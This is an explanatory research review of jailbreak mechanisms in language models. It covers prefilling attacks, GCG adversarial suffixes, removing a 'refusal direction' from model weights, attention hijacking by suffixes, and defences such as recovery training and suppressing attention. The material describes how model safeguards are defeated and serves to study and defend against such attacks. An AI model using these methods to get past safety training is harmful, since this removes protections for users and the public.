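Training on insertions also lowered GCG's success on 200 HarmBench requests from 34.5% to 2.5%. Lyu and colleagues did not report GCG results for a model trained only on harmful openings, so it is unclear how much of that drop comes from covering the whole answer.

Recovery training also has limits. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B model by prefilling its answers with 500 tokens of harmful text, far more than the 100 used in training. The model refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four benchmarks, which is unreliable but much better than the ordinary chat model, which almost never refused. Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN attack succeeded on 94% of requests to the recovery-trained model and 92% to the original, so deeper refusal training did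 not remove whatever makes those prompts work on Gemma-2.

Zhang and colleagues also found that models can still recognise harmful content deep into an answer. Inserting the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn often made a model stop and refuse. With 100 tokens of harmful text prefilled, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time, but with the template tokens inserted it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. This suggests that training has tied refusal to the start of a turn, and that later in an answer the model still has the information it needs to refuse but lacks a cue to do so.

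Other training methods can change where in the answer the effect occurs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training at positions 20 to 100, and made models more resistant to prefilling. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before answering. The trained model then differs most from the untrained one near the token that states the decision. Overwriting that token still makes replies safer or less safe, so the model still has a deciding point, but it comes later.

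### Prefilling newer models

Shallow safety training also occurs in models released after 2024. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 open-weight models and found that every model was vulnerable to some of them. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

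Across six recent models, opening the answer with a generic promise to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, while opening with a promise that named the request succeeded on 47.1%. This difference supports Zou and colleagues' decision to repeat the request in the target prefix. It also counts against a simple version of the "mode" idea, in which any agreement would switch the model into compliance.

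Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, combined prefilling with GCG's search by placing the optimised string at the start of the model's answer instead of at the end of the user's message. In their most effective version, the search lengthens the string one token at a time, up to ten tokens. They optimised each string on 25 AdvBench requests and tested it on 100 others. On Llama-3.1-8B, this version succeeded on 71 of the 100, 64 more than ordinary GCG.

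Most of that gain came from the attack's target text and gradual search rather than its new position. The target text differed slightly from the GCG baseline's. When Dotsinski and Eustratiadis gave the user-message version the same target and search, it matched or nearly matched the new attack on Llama and Gemma. The position still made a clear difference only on Qwen3-8B. None of the three models naturally opens its answers with "Sure", even for harmless requests. A target closer to a model's own style may be easier to reach, or more likely to lead to a full answer.

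Dotsinski and Eustratiadis describe two possible roles for the target prefix. The suffix may cause the model to begin with the prefix, which then causes it to continue with the harmful answer. Or the prefix's probability may be a good indicator of the model's general tendency to comply, so that a search that raises it often finds inputs that weaken refusal in other ways. The first role alone does not explain why some GCG attacks succeeded even though the model never wrote the exact target prefix. Both roles could apply to the same suffix.

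### Answers that agree and then refuse

A model can also write the target and then refuse, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the regret phenomenon in *EnJa*. In their example, a model under a GCG attack promises a plan, ends the line with a colon, and then says it cannot fulfil the request. They added a penalty on refusal phrases to the attack loss, much as TAO-Attack later did. Attackers would not need such a penalty if the opening decided the answer.

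Gemma-7B is particularly likely to refuse after an affirmative opening. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's attacks reached a loss of roughly 0.5 on both Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B, but succeeded on at most 31 of 100 requests to Gemma, compared with 71 for Llama. Three variants of a prefilled affirmative opening together worked on only 22% of requests to Gemma. But Qi and colleagues found that a Gemma-7B chat model produced harmful content more than half the time after enough prefilled tokens. The prefilled text may explain the difference. Qi and colleagues used the beginnings of actual harmful answers, and Gemma may be less likely to refuse after one of those than after an opening that only agrees to answer. This is a guess, because the two teams also used different requests and judges.

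Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. Struppek and colleagues found that, after a prefilled opening, several of these models wrote detailed harmful content in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. An attacker who can read the reasoning still gets that content. The late refusal fits the idea that training ties refusal to the start of a section of the output.

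The account's main weakness is that it doesn't explain how a suffix of 20 apparently nonsensical tokens can make "Sure, here is" likely. It explains only why making that opening likely is often enough. The table above includes the suffix's change from 0.001 to 0.50, but not how the suffix causes it. A suffix must also affect more than the opening, because *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports that many GCG suffixes make attacks more successful even when the affirmative opening is already prefilled.

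Whether a model refuses may be partly decided before it writes anything. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four reasoning models at the first token of their thinking. It predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95, while the token itself predicted almost nothing. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. They did not test GCG suffixes, and a signal that predicts refusal need not cause it. But a suffix normally sits at the end of the prompt, where this signal appears, so it could change the outcome before the model writes the first word of its answer.

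## The refusal direction

If a suffix changes the outcome before the model writes its first word, the change should be visible in the residual stream at the end of the prompt. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined the residual stream there in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single vector, the refusal direction. Removing it from the residual stream stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

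### Computing the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the chat template tokens that follow the instruction. If $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the vector for prompt $t$ at layer $l$ and template position $i$, the candidate direction is the difference between two averages:

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

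This gives one candidate for every layer and template position. To choose among them, the researchers tested each candidate on new instructions and kept the one whose removal reduced refusal the most. Adding it also had to cause refusal on harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's behaviour on those requests nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might just block the words that open a standard refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) treats this selection by intervention rather than correlation as the standard for such work.

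Let $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ be the chosen direction scaled to length 1. The number $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}$, called the projection, measures how far a vector $\mathbf{x}$ extends along the direction. The two interventions are

$$\text{removal: } \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}), \qquad \text{addition: } \mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

Removal applies at every layer and token position. Addition applies at every position, but only in the layer that the direction came from.

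Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that two harmful requests produce the vectors (2, 6) and (4, 6), with mean (3, 6), and two harmless ones produce (−2, 3) and (0, 3), with mean (−1, 3). The difference between the means is $\mathbf{r}$ = (4, 3), which has length 5, so the unit vector is $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ = (0.8, 0.6). A new harmful request produces (5, 5). Its projection onto $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, and removing the direction leaves (5, 5) − 7 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.6, 0.8), which has a projection of zero. The component at right angles to the direction stays the same. A harmless request at (−1, 2) has a projection of 0.4. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ moves it to (3, 5), with a projection of 5.4, close to the harmful average of 6.

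### Removing and adding it

Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally used a stock refusal phrase in 95% of its answers to harmful requests, and a safety classifier judged 97% of the answers safe. Removing the direction lowered these figures to 1% and 15%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that this could be dangerous.

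An altered Llama-3 model could still write a standard refusal sentence when the user asked for one, so removing the refusal direction does more than block certain words. Most general benchmark scores barely changed, but all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods. Its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse.

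An attacker who has the weights can edit them to make the removal permanent, and this attack can be compared directly with GCG. The table shows success rates on HarmBench in per cent. The GCG figures are for models with their default system prompt.

| Model | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt | GCG, one suffix per request | GCG, one shared suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
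| Llama-2-7B | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 | 8.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen-14B | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 | 75.5 |

On Qwen, removing the direction works about as well as a suffix tailored to each request. On Llama-2 with its system prompt, tailored suffixes work much better. If suffixes worked only by suppressing this direction, removing it completely should be at least as effective. Either tailored suffixes also do something else, such as making the affirmative opening likely by another route, or the system prompt makes Llama-2 refuse in a way that does not depend on the direction. The wording of the system prompt alone does not explain the difference, because giving Llama-2's prompt to Qwen-7B with the direction removed lowered the attack success rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%.

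Arditi and colleagues also ran base models on the same kinds of instructions. The direction they had computed from each chat model was already strongly present in its base model on harmful requests and weak on harmless ones. This suggests that safety training connected an existing direction to refusal rather than creating a new one. It also makes the name doubtful, because a base model doesn't refuse, so the direction must represent something else there, perhaps harm or danger. They acknowledge that its meaning is unclear and use the name only to describe what it does.

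### One suffix on one model

To test how a suffix affects the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues used GCG to optimise 100 suffixes of 20 tokens, each for a different AdvBench behaviour. One suffix worked on a wide range of requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful instructions that this model refuses and ran each one alone, with this suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the direction and the residual stream at the last token. Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the vector's length. In the toy example, it is 0.99 for the harmful request at (5, 5) and 0.32 for the harmless average.

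The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random suffixes, but it fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial suffix. Unfamiliar text at the end of a prompt is therefore not enough to lower the similarity in this model.

The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests contributed much less when the adversarial suffix was added, and their attention shifted from the request to the suffix.

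These results describe one suffix on one small model. Arditi and colleagues wanted to study more suffixes, but had difficulty finding ones that worked across requests and models. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, by contrast, reports GCG suffixes that worked broadly even when the search had used a single request. Arditi and colleagues chose their suffix because it worked unusually broadly. The other 99 suffixes may lower the same signal on the requests they were made for, or they may work differently.

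### More than one direction

Taking a difference of averages produces exactly one vector per layer and position, so the method can't reveal whether other vectors also control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others by gradient descent. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it had little effect on harmless answers. They then extended the search to sets of vectors $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_N$ at right angles to each other, and required that every mixture

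$$\mathbf{r} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

also control refusal. The mixtures form a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. In smaller models, more of the directions in the larger cones had little effect.

Directions at right angles can still be part of the same mechanism. Removing one at an early layer changes what later layers compute, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that this also weakened the other. They therefore trained further directions to meet a stricter condition, in which removing either one of a pair should not change the activations' similarity to the other at any layer. Several such directions still controlled refusal, though each additional one was weaker. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together jailbroke the model more often than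 removing the averaged direction.

This seems to conflict with the finding that removing a single direction nearly eliminates refusal. Both could be true if several directions contribute to a total and the model refuses when that total is high enough. With invented contributions of 6, 3 and 3 and a threshold of 10, removing any one direction stops the refusal, and removing two makes it less likely to return. "A single direction" would then mean that removing one is enough to stop refusal, and a suffix could succeed by lowering a contribution that Arditi and colleagues did not measure.

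Wollschläger and colleagues showed that text can weaken such a direction. They ran GCG with its usual target and an extra term that rewarded suppressing one of the independent directions. The resulting suffixes weakened that direction considerably and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. Ordinary GCG has no such term, so its suffixes may not affect this direction at all. The directions may be less distinct than they appear, because the researchers trained all of them on the same target answers.

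### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its own tendency to refuse. They compared the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token. At the instruction token, harmful requests that the model had answered lay close to harmful requests it had refused. At the template token, they lay close to harmless requests it had answered. Harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused lay close to answered harmless requests at the instruction token and to refused harmful requests at the template token. The instruction token thus seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the template token whether the model will refuse it.

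The averages at the last instruction token give a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1 on Llama-2. Adding either vector to a harmless request causes refusal, so they needed a different test to tell the two apart. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed such answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

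On the forum LessWrong, a reader of their post about the work objected that a model that replies "No" to this question has answered it, not refused. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may be shallow and mainly make the model produce words that sound like a refusal. If so, the direction may encode a style of reply more than a decision to withhold help. A later paper, *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026), studies the separation between recognising harm and refusing in individual attention heads. It scales the heads' outputs and checks whether the model's judgement of harm changes, to find which heads serve recognition and which serve refusal.

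Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was low overall for jailbreak prompts, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also barely changed its harmfulness signal. Some attacks therefore seem to stop the model from refusing without stopping it from recognising harm. An attack success rate can't distinguish this from a failure to recognise harm, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out that the two problems call for opposite remedies. If the model fails to recognise harm, it needs more or better safety data, but if it recognises harm and still doesn't refuse, developers need to repair the link between the two.

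*HARC* (2026) tries the second remedy by fine-tuning a model to tie the two directions together, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability. Zhao and colleagues instead used the harmfulness signal as a detector, which caught 75% of persuasion jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety classifier. However, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) concludes that such detectors do no better than the model's own refusals when both raise the same number of false alarms. A signal that survives a jailbreak may still be too noisy to be of much practical use.

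### Whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) compared 25 types of jailbreak, including GCG suffixes, on four chat models. For each type that worked, they measured the residual stream in a middle layer at the end of the instruction, and averaged the difference between prompts with and without the jailbreak. They then subtracted this average from the residual stream while the model answered prompts that had previously jailbroken it.

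Vectors derived from one type of jailbreak also stopped very different types. On the three models where GCG worked well enough to yield a vector, subtracting that vector stopped every previously successful jailbreak in the test, including role play and requests for poems. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left 57% to 66% of them working. Adding the GCG vector to plain harmful requests jailbroke the same three models 79% to 93% of the time, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

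Ball and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors share a component. Movement away from refusal is a simple candidate. Every successful jailbreak turns a refusal into an answer, so every vector probably contains some of this movement, and subtracting the vector pushes the model back towards refusing. That would happen even if a role play and a GCG suffix suppressed refusal through unrelated mechanisms. A useful check would be to subtract the vectors from the model's activations on harmless prompts. If the model then refused those too, the vectors would be controlling refusal in general and would reveal little about how each jailbreak works.

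Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks work by making a prompt look harmless to the model. Successful jailbreaks usually made the model's activations less similar to a harmfulness vector, but larger drops in similarity did not reliably go with higher success rates. Poems caused one of the largest drops without being among the most effective attacks, and a role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests to Qwen with only a small drop. Ball and colleagues measured similarity at a template token, where Zhao and colleagues later found that models represent refusal rather than harmfulness. Consistent with that finding, the drops were smaller on most models when Ball and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead. They describe this part of their evidence as correlational.

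*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) concludes instead that different jailbreaks use distinct mechanisms. Its evidence comes from probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal states, which were used to predict which of 10,800 attempts using 35 attack methods would succeed. The probes were accurate on the kinds of attack they had seen in training, but on unseen kinds they were accurate only when the attacks were related to those in training. Interventions based on non-linear probes also had larger and more reliable effects than those based on linear probes, which is evidence against explaining jailbreaks entirely by linear directions.

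The two studies are compatible if attacks act on the model in different ways but all end up suppressing refusal. Suppose that role play succeeds when the fictional frame is strong, and a suffix succeeds when it draws attention away from the request. A probe trained on role play would learn to detect the frame and be useless on suffixes. Subtracting a vector from the residual stream could still stop both attacks, since both have to prevent a refusal. Results from readable jailbreaks therefore may not apply to GCG's nonsense suffixes, even if both produce similar activations at the last template token.

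### Optimising against the direction

If suppressing the refusal direction is how suffixes work, a search could target it directly. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, did this with Activation-Guided GCG, which keeps GCG's token search but drops the target prefix. Its simplest loss penalises the projection at one layer $l^*$ and one position $p^*$, and its broadest penalises the projection at all $L$ layers and all positions $P$:

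$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} = \big(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top \mathbf{x}_{p^*}^{(l^*)}\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{L\,|P|}\sum_{l}\sum_{p \in P}\big(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top \mathbf{x}_{p}^{(l)}\big)^2$$

Of the three other versions of the loss, one covers all positions at one layer, one covers all layers at one position, and one pushes the single projection below zero. The researchers optimised one suffix with each loss for 200 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested each suffix on new harmful requests. The table gives the results in per cent.

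| Method | No refusal phrase | Harmful (Llama Guard) | Harmful (HarmBench judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard GCG | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| One layer, one position | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| Same, pushed below zero | 81 | 3 | 3 |
| One layer, all positions | 81 | 3 | 1 |
| All layers, one position | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| All layers, all positions | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Direction removed from the model | 98 | 54 | 62 |

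By the first measure, suppressing the direction everywhere works better than suppressing it at a single site, and Cakar and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is spread across the network. But the first measure is very weak here, because 39% of answers contained no refusal phrase even without an attack, and neither judge rated any of those answers harmful. The order reverses under the HarmBench judge, which rated 1% of answers harmful for the broadest loss and 4% for the single site, but both numbers are too small to support a ranking. Each row also describes only one suffix from one search.

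Cakar and colleagues mention another explanation, that a broader loss gives the search a more informative gradient. Also, tokens can't attend to later ones, so a suffix can't change the projections at the tokens of the request before it. It can lower the broadest loss only at the suffix and template tokens. Part of that loss's advantage could come from choosing suffix tokens that already have small projections, which would be little evidence of where the model stores refusal.

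The contrast with the last row is more informative. Removing the direction inside the model produced harmful answers to 62% of requests, while no suffix exceeded 4% by the same judge. The suffixes may not have lowered the refusal signal far enough in 200 steps, since standard GCG also failed in this short search. Or they may have lowered it but disturbed the model so much that it gave useless answers. The first would be a failure of the optimiser, while the second would show that a low refusal signal isn't enough for a working jailbreak. Comparing the projection each suffix reached with the judges' verdicts would help to distinguish the two.

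### What a stronger test would look like

The interventions on 13 models are good causal evidence that the direction controls refusal. The evidence that suffixes work by suppressing it is much weaker. Arditi and colleagues chose the direction because it determines whether the model refuses, and the suffix because it stops the model from refusing. Finding low activation along the direction under that suffix therefore adds little to the fact that the model did not refuse.

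The finding is still somewhat informative. The researchers computed the direction from plain requests, without jailbreaks, and the signal could have stayed high while later layers overrode it. With this suffix it did not stay high, so the change occurs earlier in the network. But much of the later evidence has the same weakness. *TERM* (2026), a defence built without reference to the direction, moves GCG prompts on Llama-3.1-8B towards it, but any defence that restores refusals would be expected to do this. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) likewise notes that earlier studies found internal changes that accompany jailbreaks but did not show that a particular feature of a prompt causes the refusal direction to weaken.

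To test whether a suffix works by lowering the projection onto the refusal direction, a researcher can lower the projection by the same amount without the suffix. Suppose a suffix lowers the projection from 7 to 1 and makes the model comply with 80% of requests. The researcher removes the suffix, lowers the projection to 1 at the same layers and positions, and measures compliance again. A rate of 75% would mean that the drop accounts for nearly all of the suffix's effect, while a rate of 10% would mean that the drop is mostly a by-product. The lower rate is plausible, because the direction that Biroli's probe found for random alterations failed a similar test. Adding the direction back while the suffix is present would prove little, because addition makes a model refuse even to discuss yoga and so would probably restore refusal whatever the suffix had done.

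The account would also gain support if the projection onto the refusal direction predicted the success of untried suffixes better than a simpler estimate does. Arditi and colleagues estimate refusal without the direction by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that usually begin a refusal and computing $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, where $P$ is the sum. If the projection made better predictions, it would contain information that the first-token estimate lacks. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the direction to study which attacks transfer.

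Even a direction that passed both tests would not explain why the suffix's 20 tokens lower the signal when 20 random tokens do not, because the direction is computed without any suffix. The best lead in Arditi and colleagues' data is the eight attention heads whose attention shifted from the request to the suffix.

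## Attention drawn from the request to the suffix

Arditi and colleagues singled out eight attention heads that normally carry a refusal signal from the request to the end of the prompt. An adversarial suffix may suppress refusal by drawing these heads' attention away from the request, so that they carry less information from it. Added length doesn't explain this shift in attention, because the shift also appeared when the adversarial suffix was compared with random suffixes of the same length.

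Tokens compete for attention because of how a head computes its weights. The head gives each token $j$ a score $z_j$, which is high when the token's key vector matches the query vector of the position that is collecting information. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to one, $a_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_t e^{z_t}$. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, work out what happens when an attacker adds tokens. If $Z_{\text{old}}$ is the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over the original tokens and $Z_{\text{added}}$ the same sum over the new ones, then

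$$\text{new attention to the request} = \text{old attention to the request} \times \frac{Z_{\text{old}}}{Z_{\text{old}} + Z_{\text{added}}}$$

Any suffix therefore takes some attention, and one with high scores takes most of it. The formula holds only if the suffix leaves the original tokens' scores unchanged. This is less likely to be true in later layers, where the position collecting information already contains information from the suffix.

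In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured the loss of attention to the request on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their attention rate is the last input token's attention to the request during an attack, divided by its attention to the request when the request is given alone. They ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests with 60-token suffixes for 2,000 steps, and the rate fell on every model. On Gemma2-9B, the median over all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end.

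The suffix had 60 tokens throughout, so its length can explain only the first drop, from 1 to 0.8. By the formula above, $Z_{\text{added}}$ is a quarter of $Z_{\text{old}}$ at a rate of 0.8 and 2.3 times $Z_{\text{old}}$ at a rate of 0.3. In a typical head, the search would have increased the ratio of $Z_{\text{added}}$ to $Z_{\text{old}}$ about ninefold, although GCG's loss has no term for attention.

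The same pattern appeared with Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN and with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with example conversations in which an assistant complies. These methods offer no clear path from a failed prompt to a successful one, so Hu and colleagues worked backwards, replacing 12.5%, 25%, 50% or all of the attacker's text with the placeholder "x". The more text they masked, the more attention the request regained and the less often the attack worked.

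Those results show that jailbreaks, including readable ones, often coincide with a loss of attention to the request, but they don't establish that this loss causes the jailbreaks. Masking also removes any other effect the text has. A median over all heads gives the same weight to heads that play no part in refusal as to heads that do.

### Single-request suffixes differ in reach

If attention matters, it should also help to explain why some suffixes work on far more requests than others. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* found large differences even among suffixes that GCG had optimised on one request each. The best of 50 such suffixes for Llama-2 worked on 92% of all the harmful requests. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 behaviours together, and it worked on 84% of unseen ones. A search on one request can therefore, by luck, produce a suffix that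 works at least as broadly, though the two tests used different requests.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, focused on differences in how broadly suffixes work. They ran GCG 300 times on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, targeting a single harmful instruction in each run. They also kept suffixes from intermediate steps, which brought the total to 1,200. They measured a suffix's universality by its success across 741 harmful instructions. With this many suffixes, it is possible to study what the broadly effective ones have in common, whereas Arditi and colleagues had studied just one suffix.

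### Blocking and restoring the path

The first task was to find how the suffix affects the answer. The suffix can't alter the internal states of the request before it, but the template tokens and every token of the answer can attend to the suffix.

Attention knockout blocks such a route to see whether the attack then fails, which would show that the attack needed it. The researcher picks a group of source tokens and a group of receiving tokens, and sets the attention scores between them to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes the corresponding weights exactly zero and leaves the text and all other connections in place.

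Ben-Tov and colleagues found that the attack depends on information passing from the suffix to the last chat template tokens. When they blocked this flow, the jailbreak failed.

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the route from the suffix to the template tokens is also sufficient for the attack to work. They recorded chosen internal values while the model ran on a successful attack, then inserted those values into a run that would otherwise fail. If the second run produced a harmful answer, the inserted values were enough. The values that pass from the suffix to the template tokens were mostly enough, so other routes contribute comparatively little.

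Both findings held even when the researchers prefilled the answer with an affirmative opening. This is a harder test because the suffix no longer has to make that opening likely, and the answer's tokens can attend to the suffix directly. The route through the template tokens still mattered, which suggests that the suffix changes the state of those tokens and that the model keeps using that state as it writes.

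This fits Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' finding that inserting a fresh set of template tokens deep into a harmful answer often makes a model stop and refuse. If a model gathers the information it needs to refuse at the template tokens, an attacker would want to interfere there. Such interference may also explain why recovery training nearly eliminated prefilling attacks but left GCG with much of its success, since prefilling leaves the template tokens untouched.

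### The dominance score

Knockout shows that a route matters, but not how strongly a given suffix uses it. Attention weights are an imperfect measure of that strength, because a head adds each token's value vector, multiplied by its attention weight, to the residual stream. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a token can attract a lot of attention and still have little influence if its value vector is small, while a token with a large value vector can dominate the output.

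Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measure what each part of the input contributes to the attention output. Let $\mathbf{c}_T$ be the contribution of part $T$ to one template token at one layer, summed over the part's tokens and over all heads, and let $\mathbf{y}$ be the sum of the contributions from all parts. Written as a share of the whole, the dominance of part $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\mathbf{c}_T^\top \mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2}$$

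The shares sum to one. A part's share is high if its contribution is large and points in the direction of the total, and negative if its contribution opposes the total.

In the invented example below, the input has three parts, the layer has a single head, and the vectors have two dimensions.

| Part of the input | Attention weight | Value vector | Contribution | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
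| Request | 0.2 | (5, 10) | (1, 2) | 0.20 |
| Adversarial suffix | 0.4 | (15, 5) | (6, 2) | 0.70 |
| Template tokens | 0.4 | (2.5, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.10 |

The contributions add up to (8, 4), whose squared length is 80. The suffix's dot product with this sum is 6 × 8 + 2 × 4 = 56, so its dominance is 56/80 = 0.70. The suffix receives the same attention as the template tokens but has seven times their dominance.

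If we replace the suffix with a random one that has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of (5, −5), and the request's weight rises to 0.4, the contributions become (2, 4), (1, −1) and (1, 0), which total (4, 3). The request's dominance is now 0.80 and the suffix's is 0.04. The template token mostly takes in information about the request, as it would without any suffix.

On Gemma2-2B, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other suffix types compared. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking, because the suffix takes over a process that normally gathers information from the whole prompt.

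### Dominance and universality

Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to be more universal, meaning that they worked on more instructions. At layer 20 of 26, the correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55. If both are roughly normally distributed, the suffix with higher dominance in a random pair would be the more universal one about 69% of the time. Dominance is therefore a useful predictor, but most of the variation in universality must come from something else.

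The design could also inflate the correlation. The 1,200 suffixes come from only 300 runs, so many are earlier and later versions of one another. A half-finished suffix probably has low dominance and low universality because the search has not got far. If the correlation includes these suffixes, part of it may reflect how far each search had progressed. Measuring the correlation among only the 300 final suffixes, or among suffixes with equal attack loss, would be a cleaner test.

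Changing the search gives better evidence than observing it. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards dominance, so the search favours suffixes that hijack the template tokens as well as making the target prefix likely. This raised universality by a factor of up to five in some cases. It needed no extra computation, because the attention values are already available from the forward and backward passes that the search runs. The search still used a single request, so the new term gave it no information about other requests.

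If search progress alone produced the correlation, we would not expect that result. But the result does not prove that dominance itself makes suffixes universal, because the extra term could affect the search in other ways, such as keeping it from fitting the wording of one request too closely. A fivefold improvement is also easier to reach from a low starting point, since a suffix that already works on 30% of requests can improve by a factor of 3.3 at most.

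The score helps predict which suffixes will work on many requests. It is less clear that it predicts which requests a given suffix will work on, and an explanation of jailbreaks would have to cover both.

### Suppressing the hijack

If the attack works through a few unusually strong contributions to the template tokens, weakening them should restore refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this on three models, scaling down the strongest contributions as the models ran, without changing their weights. Attack success fell from about 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model. Scores on tests of general usefulness fell by at most about two percentage points.

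The starting success rate of 60% depends on the mix of prompts the researchers chose for the test, so it does not estimate how often GCG succeeds in general. The reduction is the informative result. Suppression stopped at least three in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

This intervention blocks most attacks while hardly changing ordinary answers, so it must be acting on something that ordinary prompts use little. Adding the refusal direction can also stop attacks, but it makes a model refuse harmless requests as well. Because it simply pushes the model towards refusing, it is weaker evidence of where in the model the attack acts.

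Hu and colleagues' defence is harder to interpret. It divides the attention scores by a temperature below one before the softmax, which gives high-scoring tokens more weight and low-scoring tokens less. On a set of jailbreaks that had all worked before, the success rate fell to an average of 51% across four models, ranging from 28% on Gemma2-9B to 75% on Mistral-7B. Hu and colleagues note that this sharpening may help by concentrating attention on the request, so that the model recognises the harm and refuses, or on the attacker's text, so that the model loses track of the request and writes something useless. In the second case the defence would work by making the loss of attention worse, so its success is not evidence that losing attention to the request causes jailbreaks.

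### Suffix tokens as attention sinks

Transformers already give some tokens, called attention sinks, far more attention than their meaning would justify. The usual example is the marker at the beginning of the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, by Wong, Zhang and colleagues, describes a further class of sinks among other tokens, which behave differently from that marker.

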